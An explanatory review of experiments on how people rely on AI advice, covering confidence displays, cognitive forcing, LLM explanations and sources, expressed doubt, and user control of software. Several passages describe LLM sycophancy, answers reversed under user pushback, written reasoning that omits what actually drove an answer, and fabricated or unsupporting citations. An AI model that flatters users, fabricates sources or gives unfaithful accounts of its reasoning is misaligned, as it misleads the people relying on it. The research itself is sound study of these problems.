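A confidence score changes from case to case, so it can show users which answers to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* with 72 online workers, who predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, the workers made their own prediction for each of 40 more people, then chose between it and the model's. Half the workers saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

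When the model was more than 80% confident, people who saw its confidence score switched to its answer more often than people who didn't. Those who saw no score switched at about the same rate regardless of the model's confidence. But the final answers of people who saw the score were no more accurate than those of people who didn't.

Zhang and colleagues think this was because people and the model found the same cases hard. Suppose the loan tool shows low confidence on 20 of the officer's 100 applications and gets 11 of them right. If she would get only 10 right by herself, the warning is accurate, but using her own judgement instead means she gets one fewer right. On the other 80 applications, she already agrees with the tool most of the time, so encouraging her to follow it changes few of her answers. The warning becomes useful if she has information that the tool lacks, such as that an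 applicant has just started a better job.

The researchers tried to give some participants this kind of advantage by showing them each person's marital status and hiding it from the model. This made no significant difference to how much participants benefited from seeing the model's confidence. But including marital status only raised the model's accuracy from 83% to 84%, so participants gained very little by knowing it. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with an expert who has important information that the model lacks.

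People may also rely on other numbers more than on confidence scores. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) returned to the speed-dating task and showed people both the model's overall accuracy and a confidence score for each prediction. The model's confidence affected how likely people thought it was to be correct, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people had seen for themselves affected whether they followed it. This doesn't contradict the census experiment, because Rechkemmer and Yin mainly compared people who saw a more confident model with people who saw a less confident one, rather than testing whether each person used the scores to decide which predictions to follow.

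A newer experiment shows that better handling of an AI's mistakes can be offset by less agreement with its correct answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles got 24.6% right alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% right with various kinds of AI support. Those who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations by an LLM. But they also agreed with fewer of its correct answers (75.8% against 84.2%), and the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

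### Telling users where the model is weak

Users can't tell from a number such as 60% why the model might be wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to find the kinds of people whose incomes the first model tended to get wrong. It sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how accurate the first model was for "similar individuals". The researchers left out the sorting rules because they thought the full tree of rules would overwhelm people. So participants saw a more specific accuracy figure but no description of the first model's weakness.

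The 272 participants predicted whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, and learned after each prediction whether they were right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

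Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Confidence seems to have been more useful here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, even though the task was much the same. One possible reason is that people here were almost as accurate as the AI, so their own judgement was a better substitute when the AI was unsure. The feedback may also have helped in both experiments, so it can't easily explain the difference.

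The results also show that a misleading score can lead people to accept more mistakes. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that the screen gave a proper warning for four of them and wrongly suggested high accuracy for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who also saw its confidence had about 40% lower odds of accepting a mistake that came with a warning, but almost three times the odds of accepting one with a misleading score. Showing the accuracy for similar people had the same two effects, and the differences between the two designs could be due to chance.

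Whether such a display helps therefore depends on how often the AI is confidently wrong. The researchers had fixed this at half of its mistakes, but a bank would have to measure it with its own loans. The second model was also not very accurate. It could tell the first model's right answers from its wrong ones 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another approach is to disclose a weakness before people start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in the UK an AI that checks photographs of skin for melanoma. The introduction showed some of them that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same skin could greatly change the AI's result. Everyone then rated 15 predictions for trust and accuracy. The disclosure had a small effect on these ratings, mostly in comparison with people who had seen no examples. It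 had no lasting effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for differences between people. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what the introduction told them. Their figures support this less strongly than the paper suggests. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust ratings and the AI's actual performance, but the AI's performance differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. The set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings, and the introduction for a further 5.4%. Participants also rated the AI's predictions without making a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether disclosure would stop anyone from relying on a bad prediction.

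### Cognitive forcing

All these designs give people more information and leave them to decide whether to think about it, whereas cognitive forcing tries to make them think. As *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains, the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a quick judgement. For example, a doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

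Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a swap and showed how much it would reduce the carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. The forcing designs worked as follows:

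- On demand: people saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- Update: people chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

The three did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
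|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: removed and replaced correctly | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance when people chose which ingredient to remove, but did not eliminate it, since people without AI were right about the same meals almost twice as often. For the complete swap, which people found much harder, overreliance fell so little that the drop could have been due to chance.

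Forcing also did not improve accuracy over all the meals. With forcing, people removed the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often when the AI was wrong but only 1 point more often overall, so they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. The researchers did not report this comparison, and the figures are approximate, but the drop suggests that forcing made people reject some good advice as well as bad.

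The evidence that people dislike forcing designs is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. People rated these designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64), but found the task no more difficult. Their ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were slightly lower, but these differences were not significant. People who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is the clearest sign of a trade-off. A company that chooses a design by customer satisfaction could therefore choose one that makes mistakes harder to notice.

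Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to test whether the benefit depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, people with a high score got the complete swap right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% with ordinary explanations. People with a low score got it right 6% and 3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about 20 points on the easier choice of what to remove. Forcing may get most people to notice that something is wrong but lead only those who enjoy the effort to find the best answer.

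### When the advice arrives, and from whom

The update and wait designs are versions of designs from earlier studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite. People in those studies made better decisions if they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, or if the AI's answer arrived after a delay. Asking for a first answer stops people from starting with the AI's answer and looking for reasons to agree. A delay gives people time to form their own opinion but doesn't require them to. Letting people ask for advice addresses a different problem, which is that people may resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their first idea.

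None of these designs gives people new information about the case, which may be why answering before they saw the AI's advice didn't make people better at choosing when to follow it in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. The designs also take time. If a loan officer has four minutes for each application, a 30-second wait uses an eighth of that time, or 50 minutes over 100 applications. She may also spend the wait reading her email instead of thinking about the application.

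A second opinion adds information if it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. Lu, Wang and Yin tested second opinions from another person or another AI in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024). When people always saw a second opinion, they relied less on wrong advice from the first AI but also rejected more of its right advice. When they could choose when to ask another person, they sometimes relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. In a bank, a second opinion from a colleague would also take the colleague's time, which is a good reason to ask for one only in doubtful cases.

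### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 Tim Miller, whose survey of how people explain things to each other influenced much of this research, proposed a more radical change called evaluative AI. He objected that a recommendation with an explanation gives people reasons for only one answer, which they must then accept or reject. An evaluative tool makes no recommendation. The loan officer would pick a possibility, such as the applicant repaying the loan, and the tool would show the evidence for and against it. She could then do the same for the applicant defaulting, and decide which is more likely.

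This fits Miller's earlier finding that people want to know why one thing is true instead of another. It also removes the answer that people might copy. Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, but they also underrelied slightly more.

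Bansal et al. and Palod et al. tested two-sided arguments, which come close to this design. People agreed with the AI less often than when they saw a one-sided argument, but they were not clearly more accurate. Both experiments kept the AI's answer on the screen, so they don't show what happens when it is removed.

Leaving out the recommendation also withholds useful information when the AI is much more accurate than its user. A loan officer who is right about 60 loans in 100 when working alone would benefit from seeing the recommendations of a tool that is right about 80. Evaluative AI makes more sense for experts who can weigh the evidence themselves, or for decisions where people disagree about what a good outcome is.

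### How much extra doubt is worth it?

Most of these designs reduce overreliance partly by making people more doubtful in general, which does more harm as AI gets more accurate. Suppose the tool is right about 80 applications and wrong about 20. A new screen leads the officer to reject an extra 10% of the wrong recommendations, which corrects two decisions. If it also leads her to reject an extra 2.5% of the right ones, she makes two new mistakes and her overall accuracy stays the same. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, rejecting about 0.5% more of its right recommendations would cancel the gain.

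However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so a designer has to decide which mistakes matter most before choosing where to slow people down. If approving a bad loan costs the bank five times as much as refusing a good one, a screen that makes the loan officer doubt the tool's approvals could be worthwhile even if it lowers her accuracy. If the harm is mainly to applicants the tool wrongly refuses, the bank should make her doubt its refusals instead.

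Adaptive designs try to avoid the trade-off by interrupting people only when it is likely to help. The simplest rule is to add a pause or a second opinion when the AI's confidence is low. The census experiment shows that this may not be enough, because the person may be just as unsure. Ventura and colleagues point to work that also estimates how likely the person is to be right about each case. If an officer has done well with seasonal workers, for example, the tool could prompt her to use her own judgement on them and show its recommendation straight away for everyone else. *Enhancing Intuitive Decision-Making and Reliance Through Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), a review of 84 studies, lists two broader versions of the idea: fitting the support to each person's way of deciding, and dividing the work differently as the situation changes.

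*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an adaptive design against fixed ones. People predicted incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, and an LLM commented on what each piece of information implied about the AI's recommendation. Showing all the comments, either together or one by one, made no significant difference to accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. The researchers then built a system that predicted how each comment would affect a person's decision and chose which ones to show. With this version, people relied on the AI more appropriately.

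But a system that can predict which comments will change someone's mind can also push them towards a wrong answer. It has to estimate when the AI is likely to be wrong, and if it bases that estimate on the AI's confidence, it will remove the safeguards when the AI is confident but wrong. A designer could guard against this by also adding the pause to a few randomly chosen cases and checking how many confident mistakes people catch there.

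## What changes when the AI answers in fluent language?

Most of the designs described so far suit an AI that gives one short recommendation that is either right or wrong. An LLM may instead write four paragraphs about a loan application, three of them accurate and one wrong about how long the applicant has had her job. The loan officer can keep some parts and drop others. Researchers then can't score the officer just by checking whether she followed the advice, as with the cover letter in Liao's example.

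Explanations such as feature attributions come from a separate calculation, and a designer can leave them off the screen. An LLM usually gives its reasons in the same text as its answer, whether or not the user wants them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that this text is an argument for the answer and not necessarily a description of how the model arrived at it.

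### Answers that people use in pieces

Researchers can avoid the scoring problem by planting mistakes in an LLM's answers and counting how many end up in people's work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with 77 people from two universities. Participants used a chatbot to help them rank items by importance for survival, summarise an article and plan a trip. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

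People who let few mistakes through tended to read the task carefully first and to edit text after pasting it. People who let many through often skipped the initial reading, kept going back to the chatbot's answers and copied whole sections. Some of them doubted a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, but accepted it anyway.

Liu and colleagues hope that software could use these signs to decide when to interrupt someone. But the signs are only correlated with overreliance. Someone who finds a task hard may both copy more and miss more mistakes, and in that case making it harder to copy wouldn't help them spot errors. The measure also covers only overreliance, so a person who ignored the chatbot completely would get a perfect score, however much good material they rejected.

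### When written reasons help

Most other experiments on LLMs avoid these difficulties by going back to questions with one right answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports three such experiments. In the first, 27 students worked out the missing panel in up to 16 visual puzzles. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation by an LLM or a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most. They could change their answer each time.

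| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they then saw the explanation, which did not make them any more accurate. The study had only 27 participants, so it could have missed a small benefit.

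The second experiment used similar puzzles, with 100 students in five groups of 20. Students recovered from 37.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its probabilities, and from 16.2% when they read an LLM's explanations. However, recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI help (p = .055), so this is only weak evidence that the explanations made mistakes harder to notice.

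In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test. The AI was right on six of them.

| What people saw (20 in each group) | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
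| Answer and an LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the LLM's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, and people who read them scored higher than the AI's 60%. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which explanations rarely achieve. The paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so one of them is probably a mistake. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell how well these students would have done alone. Even with the best explanations, they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

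One likely reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question is a written argument, so a reader can compare the explanation with it line by line, whereas checking an explanation of a visual puzzle requires turning words back into shapes. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. But the experiments used different models and participants, so the type of task may not fully explain the contrast.

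Better-written explanations may not help people who can't check the reasons given. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Participants saw an LLM's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, and learned after each of 20 cases whether they had been right.

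The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, though only the neutral explanations increased reliance significantly compared with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive ones used exaggerated language, which may have put people off, and took people longer to act on. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. No explanation can prove that a student will pass, so participants had little to check the explanations against.

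### Sources and contradictions

An LLM can also link to its sources, which lets a user check the answer without relying on the model's argument. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An LLM called "Theta" answered half of the questions correctly. Its responses sometimes included an explanation, three links, or both. The last column below averages people's accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on the ones it got wrong.

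| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted wrong answers at a high rate partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

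Whether to show sources alone or with an explanation depends on how often the LLM is right. At the rates in the table, sources alone lead to more correct decisions only if the LLM is right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate LLM, adding the explanation would help overall, but people would accept more of its mistakes than with sources alone.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources. Participants also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened sources.

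Links to sources can reassure people even when they don't open them. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Other research that Kim and colleagues cite found that LLM search tools often attach sources that don't support their answers, and sometimes sources that don't exist. Such links could make people more confident without giving them a way to find the mistake.

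Contradictions gave some participants a warning they could notice without leaving the page. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, though this wouldn't help when the explanation for a wrong answer is consistent.

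### Putting doubt into words

When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Chatbot users normally see only the text, which may sound equally sure whether the chosen option's probability is 46% or 95%. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the estimates of 301 participants, who read LLMs' explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right.

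People who read the models' default explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' probabilities were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

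This remedy works only if the probabilities are informative. In the LSAT experiment, the LLM often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why showing people the probabilities didn't help. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that LLMs systematically fail to put their uncertainty into words on their own, and warned that this could lead to overreliance.

The choice of words may also matter. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right. For two of the groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt. Everyone could also search the web.

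| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Said they had searched the web | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 19.1% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 27.0% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 23.2% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 92.9% | 74.2% |

Users were significantly more accurate when the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure") than when it expressed none. The general wording did not raise accuracy significantly, but accuracy also did not differ significantly between the two wordings, so the evidence that the first-person wording works better is weak. People who saw the first-person wording were less willing to use the system again, which gives a company a reason to avoid it.

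The expressions of doubt appeared at random, so participants couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. They could still help because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra caution useful. In the first-person group, a doubtful opening raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. At those rates, adding doubt at random would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For a more accurate AI, the doubt has to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, as Steyvers and colleagues tried to arrange.

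The last row of the table shows another way an AI can mislead people. Almost everyone without the AI searched the web, and this group was right more often than the group with it. The AI's fluent answer seems to have replaced a search that would have served its users better.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice make people choose an answer, but outside the laboratory, people who don't know can decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how having an AI available affects that choice. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers had picked questions that their LLM almost always got wrong.

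The table shows the share of questions people left unanswered, first without AI and then with it. In the versions with money at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | People | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: people could ask a live AI | 314 | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b: people could see a recorded AI answer | 310 | 44% → 3% | – |
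| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the stakes | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The AI therefore led people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge with wrong answers. Their confidence still rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

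Financial incentives made people ask for advice less often when they had the choice, and made people with AI more accurate, but did not bring "I don't know" answers back to their earlier level. Judging from the figures in the third experiment, people with AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, and people without it lost about half a cent.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning problems, and some could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Neither time pressure nor payment combined with feedback removed this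 pattern. People who trusted AI more, or who enjoyed demanding thought less, were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers.

According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, participants accepted 93% of the chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. "Surrender" may be too strong a word. The lower rate for wrong answers suggests that people noticed some of the mistakes, and the 80% would include any wrong answers that people thought about carefully and found convincing.

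### What planted mistakes can't show

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled how often the AI was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions to do this, and Shaw and Nave gave the chatbot hidden instructions. The LSAT and puzzle experiments used questions chosen so that the AI got 60% right, and in both experiments by Kim and her colleagues it got half right. Controlling the error rate gives researchers enough mistakes to study, but it can't show how often an AI misleads people in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues report that newer LLMs were often right on five of their six film questions.

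Shaw and Nave's study also can't show whether access to AI makes people less accurate overall. By their figures, a chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time would raise people's average accuracy on those problems. "Cognitive surrender" would then lead people to miss some problems they would have solved alone, but to get more right that they would otherwise have missed.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering brings a gain on average if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Someone used to chatbots that are mostly right could reasonably expect the AI's answers to meet that condition. Hullman and colleagues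 raised the same objection to older experiments.

The experiments show that access to the AI caused people to answer questions they would otherwise have left open. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses would fall as much if the advice were usually right. If they did, many of the extra answers would be correct, and the loss would come from questions where both the person and the AI should have said "I don't know."

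### Does the displayed reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Before their main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them about its responses. Nine thought its explanations showed more or less faithfully how it had reached its answers, especially when it worked through a maths problem step by step or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about LLMs firmly disagreed. One of them said that ChatGPT had learned to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find such text useful.

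The way researchers prepare their experiments supports the point these three made. To get explanations for the main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and asked why it was correct. ChatGPT wrote a fluent argument either way. Such an argument can't show how the model reached the answer, because the researchers had supplied that answer. Steyvers and colleagues also obtained the answer to each multiple-choice question first and then asked for the explanation separately.

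Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is different because it can affect the answer, but it may still leave out something that mattered. A researcher can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning is incomplete. Kim and colleagues report in their 2025 review of earlier tests that LLM explanations often don't match the model's actual process, and that people can easily get an LLM to justify false information.

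Asking people to rate the reasoning can't replace such tests, because even an expert who can tell that a stated reason is sound can't tell whether the model used it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which examines LLMs' medical reasoning, had five doctors and ten laypeople rate answers to 30 questions from an online health forum in one experiment. The doctors judged medical accuracy and possible harm, and the laypeople judged how clear and trustworthy the answers seemed.

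As with older kinds of explanation, faithfulness matters less to someone who can check a single answer, like the students with their LSAT questions. It matters more to a bank that wants to know whether an LLM treats applicants fairly, because the model could mark an applicant down for her address and then write a sensible paragraph about her missed payments. The bank wouldn't find the problem by reading the paragraph, but it might by changing the address and running the application again.

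### An AI that agrees with its user

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users instead of challenging them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of the model behind ChatGPT because it was too sycophantic. Sycophancy makes it harder for users to calibrate their trust, because an AI's agreement is reassuring only if it might have disagreed.

The loan officer from the earlier example shows why. She is right on 60 of 100 applications. She and the tool agree on 60 of the 100, and she is right on 50 of those, or 83%, so the tool's agreement is a good reason to feel more confident. If she instead tells a chatbot her answer first, and it always agrees with her, she is still right on only 60 of the 100. If she takes its agreement as seriously as the tool's, she will feel 83% sure of decisions that are right 60% of the time.

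An article in The Next Web describes a paper in *Science*, co-written by the psychologist Anat Perry, which found that people become worse at judging for themselves when an AI consistently takes their side. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large or lasting the effect is. It also describes people asking chatbots whether to leave a job or what to do about a friend. In such cases, they may never learn from the outcome that the chatbot should have disagreed.

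Sycophancy also makes it harder to check an answer by questioning the AI. Studies cited by Kim and colleagues found that LLMs often change their answer when a user challenges it, even if nothing else has changed, so a reversal doesn't show that the first answer was wrong. Some of Kim and colleagues' own participants trusted ChatGPT less when its answers were inconsistent, so giving way to users can lower trust as well as raise it. But asking the same chatbot again can also falsely reassure users, as it did for participants in Liu and colleagues' study who questioned a planted mistake and then accepted it.

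This affects the cognitive forcing design in which people answer before they see the AI's advice. With a chatbot, the designer also has to keep that first answer out of the conversation, or the chatbot may repeat it. Even then, users can reveal their view and influence the answer by how they phrase the question, for example by asking "Is this applicant too risky?" instead of "Should we approve this loan?"

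## What does control over an AI system give its users?

A loan officer who spots a mistake in the tool's recommendation still needs a way to do something about it. HCI researchers have argued for decades about how much control people should keep over software that acts for them. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory held two public debates on the question, and excerpts appeared that year as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

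Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at things on the screen, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases that contained unexpected lines. Clicking on them revealed groups of teenagers the police had brought in on the same day in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a chart. He also thought people take responsibility for their decisions only if they feel in control.

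Maes replied that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she would still want someone else to fix it. Her group's agents learned what users liked and acted without waiting for instructions. One could be given two months to sell a second-hand CD, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes thought that agents needed good direct manipulation alongside them, and that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman accepted that software could adapt itself out of sight, as a car engine does, as long as the pedals still worked as the driver expected. Maes spoke of users either feeling in control or having control, and later experiments show that users can have one without the other.

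### When should software act by itself?

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) tried to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can start a step, and the other can refine or stop it. Horvitz illustrated his twelve principles with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar, ask first or do nothing.

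The choice depends on that probability, *p*, and on the value of each possible outcome. Suppose that opening the calendar when the user wants it is worth 1, and so is leaving the user alone when they don't. Failing to open a wanted calendar is worth 0.8, because the user can open it with a click. Opening an unwanted one is worth 0.4. LookOut should then open the calendar if

*p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · 0.4 > *p* · 0.8 + (1 − *p*) · 1

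which is true when *p* is above 0.75. If the user could dismiss the calendar with one word, an unwanted opening might be worth 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the threshold would fall to 0.5. So software that people can easily stop can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

Horvitz later helped write Microsoft's 2019 *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a list of 18 recommendations that 49 design practitioners checked against 20 products. Several are about control. For example, users should be able to dismiss or correct the system easily, and should know how their actions will affect its later behavior.

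### Control over what?

By 2020 Shneiderman was arguing that a system can have both high automation and high human control. One of his examples was the digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture.

The obvious objection is that two parties can't both make the same decision. If the camera chooses the focus, the photographer doesn't, unless they notice a bad choice in time to change it. Shneiderman himself described such a failure in 1997. A colleague borrowed his autofocus camera during one of the debates and pointed it at the stage, but it focused on a poster in the background, and almost all the photographs were unusable. The colleague controlled where the camera pointed but didn't know which part of the view it used for focusing.

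Shneiderman's claim therefore holds when the person and the software decide different things, or when the person can recognise and reverse a bad automatic choice. For the loan tool, "control" could mean any of the following:

- **Adjusting an output:** the officer changes the tool's score for one applicant.
- **Changing later behaviour:** she corrects how the tool treats seasonal workers, so that it scores the next one differently.
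- **Contesting a decision:** the applicant gets someone to reconsider her refusal.

A bank could provide one of these without the others. An override button, for example, may not make the tool any less likely to repeat its mistake, and the applicant can't use it.

### Adjusting a forecast

People often reject a good forecasting model once they have seen it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with 2,367 people. In three studies, participants saw the applications of past business students and predicted how well each student had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

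The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in that person in only one.

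This seems to conflict with the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, where people showed signs of trusting a model more after it had outperformed them. One difference is that those participants could accept or reject each prediction separately, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to either the model or the person for all the paid forecasts.

The same researchers relaxed this rule in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, and learned beforehand that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could not change the model's forecasts, while others could change them within limits. The table shows how many chose the model over their own forecasts.

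| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Study 1 (288 people) | Study 2 (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
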